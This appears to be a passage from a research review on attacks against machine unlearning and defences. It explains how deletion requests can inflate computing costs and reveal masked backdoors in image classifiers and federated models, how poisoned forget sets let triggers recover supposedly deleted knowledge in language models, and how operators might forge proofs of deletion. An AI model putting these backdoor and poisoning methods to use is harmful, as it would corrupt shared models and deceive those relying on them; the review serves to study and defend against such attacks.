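Here $\Delta\theta$ is the correction to the weights, $X$ is the remaining data in matrix form and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the error function. Since $\Delta\theta$ appears twice, doubling the correction uses four times as much of the allowance. The attacker contributes records that look normal but need unusually large corrections when the server removes them, then asks for their deletion. The request is truthful because the server did train on those records.

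In one test, a model had to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s. The server could handle 132 ordinary deletions between retrainings, but only about 8 of the attacker's. Retraining takes roughly a thousand times as long as a fast correction, so the average computing time per request rises from about 8.5 times that of a fast correction to about 110 times. The model's accuracy stayed at 95.4%, so the only symptom would be a higher computing bill. On three other datasets, the attack cut the number of fast deletions between retrainings by 67% to 79%.

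The attack worked about as well with substitute data as with the server's own training set, so keeping the data secret offers little protection. It depends on a deletion method whose running time varies with the records. Methods that always take the same number of steps are immune, though Marchant and colleagues warn that malicious records might then leave the deletion incomplete. They tested only linear models, and at the time no comparable certified method existed for deep neural networks. In federated learning, the other participants would also have to do some of the extra computation, because retraining needs their devices and data.

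### Data that hides a backdoor

In 2022, Di and others proposed an attack in which a truthful deletion request harms the model itself. In this "camouflaged poisoning", as Chen and colleagues describe it, the attacker contributes one set of data that would make the model misbehave and another that offsets the effect. The trained model therefore appears normal, and a check before the deletion finds little misbehaviour. The attacker later asks the server to delete the offsetting data, and the harmful effect emerges.

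Others soon applied the idea to backdoors in centralised systems. An early example is *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023). *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) improved the masking with influence calculations, which estimate how individual records affect a model. According to Lu and colleagues, this requires either knowledge of the provider's model or a substitute trained to resemble it. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) removed that requirement, so the attacker could prepare all its data without access to the provider's model.

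BadFU, an attack Lu and colleagues published in August 2025, extended the idea to federated learning. They simulated five participants, including one attacker who poisoned less than 2% of the combined training data. Some of the attacker's records taught the model a backdoor, and others masked it by teaching the model to ignore the trigger. The attacker otherwise followed the protocol. It trained on its own data, sent ordinary updates, and after training asked the server to delete the masking records, all of which it had actually trained on.

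The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for two standard image-recognition networks. The attack success rates exclude images that belong to the attacker's chosen class.

| Network | Measure | Before deletion | After full retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | Attack success | 21.55% | 99.32% | 90.76% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary accuracy | 84.84% | 83.90% | 83.19% |
| VGG-16 | Attack success | 11.33% | 91.02% | 49.23% |
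| VGG-16 | Ordinary accuracy | 87.46% | 87.09% | 86.67% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points in every case. In a separate test with ResNet-18, an honest participant's deletion request lowered accuracy by more than three points, so an operator watching only accuracy would have found the honest request more suspicious. The honest deletion also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 21.55% to 10.22%, so the backdoor seems unlikely to appear by accident when someone else withdraws their data.

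The masking did not fully hide the backdoor. Before deletion, the backdoor already worked on about 20% of triggered images with ResNet-18, and on nearly 40% with CIFAR-100. A tester would need to know the trigger to notice this, and only the attacker knows it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that masking works less well on complex datasets, which leaves some doubt about how well it would work with larger models and harder tasks.

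### Why exact deletion made the outcome worse

For both networks, the backdoor was strongest after full retraining, the most exact way of removing data. Suppose, to simplify, that the poisoned data push a weight up by 10 and the masking data push it down by 9, for a net effect of 1, which is too small to matter. Exact deletion removes the whole downward push and leaves 10. An approximate method that removes only 6 of the 9 leaves 7. The remaining traces of the masking data protect the model somewhat.

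The same point follows from the definition of unlearning, whose target is $\mathcal{A}(S_R)$, the model retrained on the remaining data $S_R$. Here the forget set contains only the masking records, so $S_R$ still includes the poisoned ones. Correct unlearning therefore produces a model with an ordinary backdoor, as if the attacker had never tried to hide it. Unlearning methods that approximate retraining more closely are more dangerous in this case.

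A mathematical guarantee of removal doesn't prevent the attack, because it ensures only that the masking data are gone. Unlearning with SIFU, which offers such a guarantee, raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.69% to 85.59%. Unlearning with FedU, an influence-based method without one, raised the rate on MNIST from 24.11% to 60.12%.

Robust aggregation didn't stop the attack either. When the server used the median on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 6.55% before deletion, lower than under plain averaging, but rose to 96.33% afterwards. The median had made the backdoor harder to detect during training but hadn't kept it out. Under another common rule, which drops extreme values before averaging, the success rate rose from 7.16% to 76.97%.

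The attack depends on partial deletion. Removing everything the malicious participant contributed would delete the poisoned records along with the masking ones. But a rule that allowed only complete withdrawals would be hard to apply among hospitals, because a patient's request normally concerns a single record.

### How much influence does the attacker need?

Chen and colleagues had already tested the attack by Di and others in a federated setting, as a comparison for their own attack. Its success rate was close to zero on MNIST and only about 20% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that averaging across participants dilutes the poisoned data, so the attacker would need more of it.

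This looks inconsistent with BadFU's results, but the experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Lu and colleagues gave their attacker control of a fifth of the participants and most of the target-class examples. Chen and colleagues used two attackers among 10 or 20 participants, and measured whether the model misclassified particular records. They also applied the older attack without adapting it to federated training, so its poor performance is weak evidence that the approach can't work there.

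Together, the two studies suggest that the danger is greatest when a few institutions with specialised data train a model together. Lu and colleagues say an attack across many devices would be harder, because each device takes part less often and honest updates counteract the attacker's. They expect more advanced poisoning could make up for this, but they didn't test it.

### Backdoors without false labels

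Many earlier attacks planted records with the wrong labels, which a careful inspection might catch. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) tried to avoid suspicious deletion requests. Their attacker first plants a weak signal across several classes, then strengthens it by asking the server to delete unpoisoned samples. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) object that those samples may not be the attacker's own training records, so a service that checks ownership could refuse the request.

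Zhao and colleagues set stricter conditions in their July 2026 study. The attacker's records are all correctly labelled, and the attacker may delete only those of its own records that the provider used in training. The system is centralised, and the attacker supplies about 4% of the training data. Deleting 250 images raised the attack success rate from 12.67% to 87.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.35% to 82.13% on ten classes from ImageNet.

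The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy also fell, from 93.35% to 83.24%, so deletion may simply have damaged the model and made triggered images easier to misclassify as a result. Zhao and colleagues tested this with control experiments, all using the same gradient-ascent method of deletion.

| Attacker's data in training | Data deleted | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
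| None | Random clean images | 3.93% | 7.29% | 86.29% |
| Backdoor only | Random clean images | 60.72% | 83.64% | 85.65% |
| Backdoor and masking | Unaltered originals of the masking images | 12.67% | 36.78% | 86.84% |
| Backdoor and masking | The masking images themselves | 12.67% | 87.87% | 83.24% |

Deleting random clean images, with no attacker involved, still lowered accuracy by about seven points. Most of the ten-point loss therefore seems to come from the deletion method, and an operator used to such losses might not be alarmed by it. Without the masking data, the backdoor already worked on 60.72% of triggered images before any deletion, so the masking data had been hiding it.

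The last two rows are the most informative because they start from the same model. Applying the deletion procedure to the unaltered originals of the masking images raised the success rate by 24 points, while deleting the masking images raised it by 75. About a third of the increase could therefore come from the deletion method or the ordinary content of the images, but the remaining 51 points depend on what the attacker had added. Even deleting random clean data strengthened the unmasked backdoor by 23 points, which suggests that this method can strengthen an existing backdoor whatever it removes.

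SISA splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the models affected by a deletion. With this method, the attack's success rate rose from 8.91% to 89.01%, and accuracy fell by only 0.57 points. Zhao and colleagues also reran *UBA-Inf* on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded 89.32% of the time after deletion with SISA, compared with 54.09% with gradient ascent. This fits BadFU's finding that more exact deletion can expose a backdoor more fully.

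The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' work trains a local model to simulate the provider's training and unlearning. The attacker needs suitable data and a reasonable guess about the system, but no access to the provider's weights. The attack generally still worked when the guess about the network or the unlearning method was wrong. Comparisons with rival attacks are less certain, because Zhao and colleagues adapted those attacks to their own conditions.

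Unlearning might also help an attacker remove evidence of an attack. Earlier attacks leave traces in the model that an investigator may detect, so Song, Zhao and colleagues, in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, propose a backdoor that the attacker can remove after use. An operator who inspected only the current version of the model could then miss the attack.

### Language models and working systems

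Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, whereas the language model Covenant-72B has 72 billion. Lu and colleagues say they didn't test text or generative models.

*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) examines an attack on language models in which an adversary poisons the forget set so that the model appears to have lost certain knowledge, then recovers it with a trigger in the prompt. In tests on a benchmark of book text that measures factual knowledge and word-for-word recall, the model could pass standard unlearning checks while anyone who knew the trigger could still retrieve the supposedly deleted material. This would defeat the purpose of a privacy or copyright request, but it doesn't show that a participant could use a deletion to plant new harmful behaviour in a jointly trained language model.

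These results all come from experiments, not from attacks on working services. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because operators had not yet widely deployed machine unlearning. That reasoning applies to attacks on gradient ascent and other specialised methods, but less to masked backdoors, because an operator can activate one simply by retraining without the records it was asked to delete, which is the remedy CNIL prefers.

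## Can a harmful deletion request be recognised before it is carried out?

A server that receives a deletion request can check three things before acting on it: who sent it, whether the data were in the training set, and whether removing them would harm the model. An identity check stops someone impersonating a hospital, but not a hospital that misstates its own data. A membership check, which compares the submitted records with the training records, could in principle catch such misstatements, including the altered images that Huang and colleagues used and the overstated requests in FedMUA. The masked backdoor in BadFU would pass both checks, because the attacker asked to delete its own genuine records. Only a check on the effects of the deletion could catch it, and the server can't measure those effects until it has computed the changed model.

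### Matching a submitted image to the training set

Huang and colleagues tested six membership checks for images. Five suit an operator that can't store its whole training set. The operator keeps a short fingerprint of each training image and rejects a submitted image whose fingerprint is too far from the stored ones. Four of the fingerprints are image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet). Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely when a single pixel changes, an image hash changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. The fifth method, LPIPS, uses a neural network's internal features to measure how similar two images look. The sixth needs the original images and measures the submitted image's distance from them pixel by pixel.

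These checks must tolerate small differences because honest users often have imperfect copies. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, can lose information even at its highest quality setting. Huang and colleagues therefore created honest requests by saving training images as JPEGs at several quality levels. They created malicious requests by altering 100 images, either freely or within a limit on the total change to the pixels. The limit made the attack slightly less damaging but harder to spot.

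Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it places a random malicious image further from the originals than a random honest one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Most scores were above 0.7 against unlimited alterations. Against the disguised images, scores often fell well below 0.5, meaning the malicious images were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS was highly effective against unlimited alterations but was the weakest method against disguised images. None of the six methods could stop the disguised requests without rejecting many honest ones. An operator also could not solve the problem by rejecting images that match too closely, because a user who had kept a perfect copy would match best.

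This result depends on honest users sending imperfect copies. If requesters still have the exact file, the operator can detect any alteration by comparing cryptographic hashes. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, mention hash-checking as a safeguard against requests for data outside the training set. This safeguard seems realistic for a hospital that archives its scans, but much less so for someone whose only copy of a photo was recompressed by a website.

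### Deleting the stored original

An operator that keeps all its training images can instead delete the closest stored original, as Huang and colleagues propose. The upload is only a search query, so altering it no longer changes what the model unlearns. The search could still return somebody else's photo, so the operator would be wise to limit it to images that the requester contributed.

The requester still chooses which originals to delete. In the tests with gradient ascent, the ten genuine images whose deletion left a 30.9% error were the worst of many random draws, so a deliberately chosen set might do more harm. The problem was greatest for small sets, which suggests that combining many people's requests into one batch would help. With exact unlearning, however, larger sets made the model slightly more vulnerable in 500 random draws for each size, because less data remained for retraining.

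The protocol also requires the operator to keep every training image for as long as it accepts deletion requests. A company that would otherwise have discarded those images has to hold more personal data to process the requests safely.

### When the server has no records to search

In federated learning, the server has no training records to compare with a deletion request, and some unlearning methods send it only a correction to the model. To check whether the data to be deleted was used in training, the server therefore needs some other evidence of what the participant used.

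Commitments made before training could provide one. For each record $x_i$, the participant picks a secret random number $r_i$ and computes the hash

$$c_i = H(r_i, x_i).$$

Without the random number, anyone could guess a short record, such as an age, a sex and a diagnosis, and confirm the guess by hashing it. The participant then hashes the values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, which it publishes. This structure is a Merkle tree. To show later that one record was among a million, the participant discloses the record, its random number and 20 other hashes, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. To keep the record from the server, the participant would need a zero-knowledge proof instead.

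A successful check shows that the participant declared this exact record before training began, so a record altered or invented afterwards would fail. It doesn't show that the participant trained on the record, that the record is accurate, or that deleting it is safe. The attacker in BadFU could commit to its masking records along with the rest of its data, and its deletion request would pass.

Brodzinski (2024), in *Survey of Security and Data Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, proposes that the system commit to the data and the model just before a deletion. This could expose tampering during the deletion, but the commitment is made too late to show what a participant used in training.

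### Scaling down large updates

A server that can't inspect the records can still inspect how a request would change the model. Chen and colleagues, who developed FedMUA, also tested a defence of this kind. In their MNIST experiments, the two malicious participants generally sent larger updates than the others in the early rounds. The defence identifies unusually large updates using the interquartile range, a standard measure of spread, and multiplies them by a fixed factor, such as 0.1, to reduce their effect.

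The table compares the attack's average success rate without the defence and with a factor of 0.1. Purchase is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | No defence | With defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Purchase | 91.2% | 35% |
| MNIST | 83.7% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 58% |

Scaling reduced the attack's average success rate across the three datasets from about 89% to 36%. Two existing defences did worse. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples to the training data, left the success rate at 65% on average even when such examples made up 90% of the samples. An anomaly detector reduced the success rate by only 20% on average. Scaling also takes little compute. But the attack still worked on more than half of its targets in CIFAR-10, so a bank that relied on scaling would remain exposed.

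The harder question is what happens to honest requests. Chen and colleagues write that updates above the upper quartile can count as malicious. Taken literally, this would flag about a quarter of the updates in every round, even if every participant were honest. The usual interquartile rule is more lenient. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles, it flags only values above

$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

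Under either rule, a hospital with unusual patients may legitimately need a large correction, but the server would apply only a tenth of it. The hospital might believe its data had been removed when most of their influence remained. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the defence scaled down honest requests. They also tested it only with participants that held similar data, which is when honest updates look most alike.

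To limit the influence of large updates, this defence requires the server to know the size of each one, which secure aggregation normally hides. It also seems unlikely to stop a masked backdoor, since taking the median, which limits the influence of large updates too, didn't stop BadFU.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Jasiorski and colleagues carry out deletion requests without screening them, then try to repair the damage, which they call healing. The operator holds back some data as spares. After deleting a record, it finds the most similar spare and includes it in a short period of further training. In a variant called "twins", the operator finds a substitute for each record in advance. This takes much more data, so they suggest using twins only for records that are especially important or likely to attract deletion requests.

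The healing tests used centralised image classifiers, with 30% of the data held back. Two approximate methods, Fisher and influence unlearning, were used to delete 25 images from one class. Both rely on estimates of how sensitive the model is to its weights. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without the 25 images reached 90.97% accuracy. The original model had 66.76% accuracy after Fisher unlearning and 80.33% after influence unlearning. After three more passes of training, the best results were 91.41% and 91.21%.

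The spares may have contributed little, since the 91.21% came from further training on the remaining data alone. In a harder test on MNIST, influence unlearning reduced accuracy to 11.71%. Five passes with similar spares raised it to 87.73%, but five passes with randomly chosen spares raised it to 92.65%. Similar spares did better after one pass, so they may speed up recovery more than they improve the final result.

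Healing also works against the purpose of the deletion, because a similar spare can bring back some of what the model has just unlearned. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a use in which the operator meets formal requirements but there is "not a real removal of knowledge from the model". The conflict is more serious if the spare is a second photo of the person who asked to be forgotten than if it comes from another person and restores only general knowledge, such as what a tumour looks like.

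The method would do little against FedMUA or BadFU, because these attacks leave overall accuracy almost unchanged and the operator would see nothing to repair.

### Quotas and tests after deletion

Brodzinski recommends several administrative controls for banks and online shops but gives no measurements of how well they work. They include a limit on how many requests a user can make in a given period, stronger identity checks, and a log of all requests. The operator could also notify users of requests made through their accounts, so that they can object if an impostor is responsible.

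Quotas work best against attacks that waste the operator's computing time, since these depend on repeated deletions that each take a lot of computation. They are less useful against FedMUA or altered images, where a small request is enough. Most individuals would never notice a quota because they ask only once. A hospital that forwards requests from hundreds of patients could easily exceed its quota, and the patients would have to wait.

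Brodzinski also recommends testing the model after every deletion and investigating any significant loss of accuracy. If the operator first applies the deletion to a copy of the model, it can run the test before anyone uses the new version. This would catch the most destructive requests, but probably not FedMUA or BadFU, which hardly affect overall accuracy.

Accuracy tests can also flag innocent requests. When Jasiorski and colleagues used Fisher unlearning to delete 25 photos of deer from a CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 91.5% to an average of 61.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 27.9 percentage points. The request was not malicious, and the deletion method caused the drop. A failed test is therefore a better reason to repeat the deletion with a more reliable method than to refuse it. That carries a risk, though, because retraining exposes a masked backdoor most fully.

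Brodzinski also suggests prioritising deletions that have little effect on accuracy and vetting the others carefully. This would protect the model, but the people whose data influenced it most would wait longest for deletion.

### Letting the provider choose the data

If the danger lies in the data a requester submits, the provider could refuse it. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for language models. The requester gives only a name or a short description, such as "Taylor Swift is a renowned American singer-songwriter", and the provider works out what the model should forget. The proposed system, MAGE, doesn't need the original training data.

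MAGE first asks the model about the named person ten times and extracts the people, works and places in its answers. The score of an item $v$ is the share of the $N$ answers that mention it:

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of answers that mention } v}{N}.$$

Items that recur are more likely to reflect something the model has memorised, so MAGE discards items that score below 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the test. It then queries the model about how the remaining items relate to the person and builds a network of associations. From this network it generates questions whose answer is the person's name, and the provider trains the model not to give that answer. MAGE also generates questions about related people, which help the provider preserve the model's knowledge of them.

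Li and colleagues used a benchmark of famous people to measure how closely the model's answers matched the facts it was supposed to forget. With the most effective training method, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.33. Two forget sets based on Wikipedia brought it down to 0.37 and 0.64. The score on related facts that the model should have kept also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40, and the score on general trivia fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Gentler training methods preserved more of the knowledge the model should have kept but removed less of what it was supposed to forget.

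Private individuals are more likely than celebrities to need this protection, and the model may recall too little about them for MAGE to work well. A second benchmark used fictional authors whose profiles the model had learned in one round of extra training. Before deletion, the model assigned a probability of 0.995 to the correct answers. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.035 with the benchmark's own forget set and to 0.149 with MAGE. For one author, MAGE recovered the birthplace, awards and some book titles, but missed the gender and the parents' occupations.

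This design prevents attacks that use altered records or hand-picked examples, because the requester submits neither. The provider still has to confirm that the requester is the named person or has authority to act for them. Otherwise anyone could have a model forget a rival. Li and colleagues' main experiments include no malicious requests, so the security benefit is inferred from the design rather than shown by a test.

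The idea would also be hard to apply to hospitals that jointly train an image classifier. An operator can prompt a language model to check what information it has retained about a person, but can't query a classifier that labels scans in a comparable way.

### What would an ordinary request look like?

An operator needs some idea of a normal deletion request to recognise a suspicious one. Most unlearning research assumes that people delete random records. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue that real requests will depend on people's wishes, their social circles and the data themselves. They modelled different kinds of requester mathematically and simulated their effects, but didn't observe real users.

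Their models separate adaptive requesters from collective ones. Adaptive requesters can see how earlier deletions changed the model before they decide whether to make a request. For example, someone might withdraw their data only after an updated language model begins to reproduce their personal information. Collective requesters share knowledge about the training data. For example, a guild of romance novelists might vote to withdraw all its members' books from a model at once.

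A simple case shows why shared knowledge matters. Suppose that the population consists of two equally large groups. A model classifies a group correctly if its training set contains at least one example from that group, and guesses otherwise. The training set has roughly $N/2$ examples from each group, with some random variation, and the requesters may delete $N/2$ in total. Each group then has about a 50% chance of being small enough to remove completely. Requesters who don't know the sizes have to pick a group blindly, and they succeed half the time. A collective that knows the sizes picks the smaller group and fails only if both are too large, so it succeeds three quarters of the time. Success adds 1/4 to the model's error, because the model now guesses for half the population and gets half of those guesses wrong. The ratio of the expected damage is

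$$\frac{\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = 1.5 .$$

Individual requesters gained a smaller advantage from seeing the model change between deletions, about 6% in the best example Cianfarani and Cohen found. Collective requesters gained none when the operator retrained from scratch, because they could work out the best set of deletions in advance.

In Cianfarani and Cohen's simulations, requesters deleted 9,000 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the operator retrained the model. Random deletions left accuracy at 83.2%. The simulations also included people who object because the model classifies their data confidently, and people who worry that an attacker could detect their data in the training set. Deletions by either group had about the same effect as random ones. Requesters who withdrew the most valuable images first reduced accuracy to 81.6%. Accuracy fell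 sharply, to 62.7%, only when they recalculated the images' value after each batch of deletions. That strategy requires knowledge of the whole training set, which ordinary users would not have.

The results also depended on how the operator deleted the data. With SCRUB, an approximate method based on distillation, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all for most kinds of requester.

The simulated users removed 36% of the training data, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of a few requests. But they suggest that requests made for ordinary reasons won't always form a pattern that an operator could recognise as honest. Coordination isn't a reliable sign of malice either, because the novelists in the example have a legitimate reason to act together.

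### The cost of refusing a valid request

Any check will sometimes reject an honest request, and malicious requests are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and a check catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 500 honest requests, so around 98% of the flagged requests would be honest. Real rates are unknown, but a check would have to wrongly flag very few honest requests to avoid this problem.

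An operator that rejects a valid request may break the law, and one that investigates for too long may miss the GDPR's deadline. Delay also leaves the person exposed. In CNIL's example, an insurer's model reveals the settlement of a customer's claim, and somebody could extract it while the operator reviews the request.

Strict checks also burden people with legitimate requests. To prove that a record was in the training set, they may have to send the operator another copy of the information they want deleted. Li and colleagues warn that this copy could also leak. People who have lost the original file, or access to the account they used to upload it, would find it hardest to prove their claim.

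The operator can reduce the conflict by separating the urgent steps from the risky one. It can immediately stop training on the disputed record and filter the model's outputs, then test the effect of the deletion before changing the weights. In federated learning, however, participants have their own copies of the model and can bypass the filter, so the person remains partly exposed until the operator completes the deletion and the participants replace their copies.

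## Can anyone prove that a deletion was carried out faithfully?

When an operator accepts a deletion request, the other participants usually have to trust its account of how it changed the model. A dishonest operator might skip the deletion to save computing time, keep the influence of data that improved the model, or make an unrelated change and present it as part of the deletion. Researchers have proposed several ways to check, from cryptographic proofs to simple tests of the finished model.

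### Five goals for verification

Nguyen and colleagues set out five goals for deletion in a framework called VeriFUL. Completeness means the deleted data no longer influence the model, which should perform on the remaining data like one retrained from scratch. Timeliness means the operator finishes the deletion and supplies the evidence within the legal deadline. Correctness means the operator followed the agreed procedure exactly. Exclusivity means the deletion affected only the data in the request. Reversibility means a participant who withdraws a request can have their data's influence restored.

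Some of these goals conflict. Cryptographic evidence of correctness takes time to produce, which makes deadlines harder to meet. To make a deletion reversible, the operator has to keep the old model or something equivalent, which still contains what the deletion was supposed to remove.

Exclusivity bears most directly on sabotage. Let $w$ be the weights before the deletion, $u$ the correction that the deletion requires, and $s$ anything else the operator adds:

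$$w' = w + u + s .$$

The person who asked for the deletion cares about $u$ and will probably test only that, but a backdoor planted by the operator would be in $s$. In the earlier example of five participants, the correct mean is 2 after the participant with the value 7 leaves. If the server published 2.5 instead, no participant could tell from that number alone that it was wrong, because each knows only its own value.

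Correctness and exclusivity overlap. If the agreed procedure determines every weight in the result, proof that the operator followed it also shows that $s$ is zero. But an approximate procedure can run exactly as agreed and still damage what the model learned from other people's data, especially data similar to what was deleted.

When the model is just a sum, exclusivity is easy to prove. Nguyen and colleagues suggest homomorphic commitments, which let people do arithmetic on hidden values. In a standard version, the commitment to a value $a$ with a secret random number $r$ is $\mathrm{Com}(a, r) = g^a h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Dividing one commitment by another subtracts the values inside them:

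$$\frac{\mathrm{Com}(15, r)}{\mathrm{Com}(7, q)} = \mathrm{Com}(8, r - q) .$$

If the old total and the departing value both have commitments, anyone can check that the server removed exactly that value, without learning either number. The same check works for subtracting a participant's stored update from a neural network. However, that update also influenced everyone's later updates, so the deletion would be incomplete even if the check showed that the server had subtracted the update correctly.

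### Proving every update

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) gave the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning. They assume a central server that holds the users' data and may cheat. The server and users first agree on how to initialise the model, train it and delete data from it. The server then keeps one list of hashes for the records in use and another for the deleted records. After every update, it publishes commitments to the model, the internal state of the training procedure and both lists. It must also supply three kinds of proof.

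1. When the server adds data, a proof of training shows that it obtained the new model by applying the agreed training procedure to the new records. The proof also shows that none of those records is on the deleted list.
2. When the server deletes data, a proof of unlearning shows that it applied the agreed deletion procedure and moved the requested records to the deleted list.
3. Each user who asked for a deletion receives a proof of non-membership, which shows that their record is no longer in the training data. The server only has to show that the record is on the deleted list, because the other proofs establish that no record is on both.

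The deleted list is a hash chain. If $h_k$ is the hash of the $k$-th deleted record, the server computes

$$c_k = H(c_{k-1}, h_k)$$

and publishes the latest value. Changing or removing an earlier entry would change every value after it, so the server can only add to the list.

A single proof at the time of deletion would not be enough, because the server could put the record back the next day. Users therefore have to check every later update, including those unrelated to deletion, or trust an auditor to do it. Eisenhofer and colleagues proved that, if the hash function and the proof system are secure, a server cannot feasibly prove that it deleted a record, then train on it again, and still pass every check.

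The guarantee covers only a record with a particular identifier, so a server could invent a user and enter the deleted photograph again under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, since an honest user might have the same photograph.

The proofs require far more computation than the training. For a linear regression on 100 records of ten numbers each, the proof of training took 4 minutes 32 seconds to produce and 1 minute 36 seconds to check. Proving the deletion of ten records by retraining took about 5 minutes, and proving a deletion by gradient ascent took 53 seconds. Subtracting the updates that the server had recorded for those ten records is simpler arithmetic, but the proof took 2 minutes 18 seconds because it also had to show that the recorded updates were genuine.

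### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) showed that inspecting a model's weights cannot establish whether a deletion was carried out faithfully, because training with a record and training without it can produce the same model.

Neural networks usually learn from small batches of records, and each step moves the weights according to the batch's average effect. If the model is a single number that moves towards the mean of each batch, a batch containing 2 and 7 pulls it towards 4.5, and so does a batch containing 4 and 5. A server that trained on 2 and 7 could therefore log 4 and 5 instead, and anyone who replayed the log would arrive at the same model. The server could then claim to have deleted the 7 without changing the model. With real data, the match is usually approximate.

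Thudi and others concluded that researchers needed to redefine unlearning, for example by restricting the training process so that such substitutes are harder to find. They also questioned whether "trained without this record" is a well-defined standard if the same weights can both satisfy and violate it.

Eisenhofer and colleagues respond by proving which procedure the server ran instead of examining the weights it produced. This prevents the server from falsifying its log, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that it could still retrain on batches of permitted records chosen to imitate the effect of the deleted ones. The proof of training would be valid because the server did perform that computation.

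It is unclear how practical forging is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites one study that found exact forging unrealistic on computers with fixed-precision arithmetic, and another whose experiments found forging difficult and detectable. It still treats forging as a serious threat. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has shown the chance of approximate forging to be negligible, and a server that wants to keep only some of a record's influence doesn't need an exact match.

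### Taking away the server's choices

zkUnlearner makes forging harder by preventing the server from choosing its batches. A verifiable random function produces an unpredictable number together with a proof that its owner computed it correctly, and these numbers decide which records go into which batch. With 256 records, one of them deleted, a server free to choose any batch of ten has about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ options. With random assignment it gets 26 batches in each pass through the data and has to use those.

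Random batches do not help if another record, such as a second photograph of the same scene, has almost the same effect on the model as the deleted one. zkUnlearner therefore requires the server to prove, for each record in a batch, whether its effect differs from the deleted record's by more than a set threshold. It is less clear what to do with a record whose effect is too similar. Wang and colleagues consider deleting it too, but it may belong to somebody else, and a malicious participant could exploit such a rule to force other people's legitimate data out of the model.

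The scheme also changes how the server records deletions. Instead of moving records between lists, it commits to the whole dataset once and gives each record $i$ a hidden bit $b_i$, which is 1 if the record is in use and 0 if it is deleted. If $g_i$ is the change that record $i$ calls for, then the average change in a training step over the whole dataset is

$$\frac{\sum_i b_i\, g_i}{\sum_i b_i} .$$

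After each round of requests, the new bit is the old bit multiplied by the requested one, so a 0 can never become a 1 again. Each data owner checks and signs the commitment to its own bits. This supports exclusivity, because the server cannot add records to the committed dataset, and an owner can refuse to sign if the server drops a record without being asked. The commitments also hide how many records each owner deleted, which Eisenhofer and colleagues' public lists reveal.

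### Proving a simpler kind of deletion

In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) proved deletion on a much larger model by choosing a deletion method that is easy to prove. In their setting, a company has sent a model to many phones, and each phone has adapted its copy to its owner's private data. When the company has to remove some of its own training data, every phone must change its copy and prove that it did so, without revealing its adapted weights. The roles are therefore reversed, since the company requests the deletion and the phones prove it.

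The company estimates how strongly each weight supports the forget set and publishes a mask, which marks the highest-scoring weights. The phone sets those weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve accuracy on its owner's data. Let $\theta$ be the phone's weights, $\delta$ the total change, $M$ the set of masked weights, and $C$ a matrix that estimates how sensitive the error on the owner's data is to changes in the weights. The best adjustment makes $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} C \delta$ as small as possible while setting the masked weights to zero. It is the only one that satisfies

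$$\delta_i = -\theta_i \ \text{ for } i \in M, \qquad (C\delta)_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin M .$$

The proof only has to show that the phone's answer satisfies these equations, which is much easier than proving each step of a training run. The method also uses no random batches, so a phone cannot forge a deletion by selecting which batches to use.

Maheri and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights. Accuracy on images like those in the forget set fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, compared with 50.1% for a model retrained without the forget set. Accuracy on images like the owner's went from 81.0% to 80.9%.

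Maheri and colleagues say that the proof certifies the procedure, and that only tests can show whether the model has forgotten anything. A phone could also keep its old copy of the model. More importantly for sabotage, the phone never receives the forget set, so it cannot check that the mask corresponds to that set. If the company published a mask that disabled some unrelated ability, every phone could still correctly prove that it had applied the mask.

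### What the proofs cost

The table gives the largest model for which each study measured a proof. The studies used different computers and their proofs cover different work, so the times are not directly comparable.

| Study | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Network with 4 hidden neurons | Training on 100 records, three passes | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
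| Wang and colleagues | Network with 4 hidden neurons | One training step on 50 records | 0.94 s | 0.2 s |
| Maheri and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | One approximate deletion | About 2 h | 10 min |

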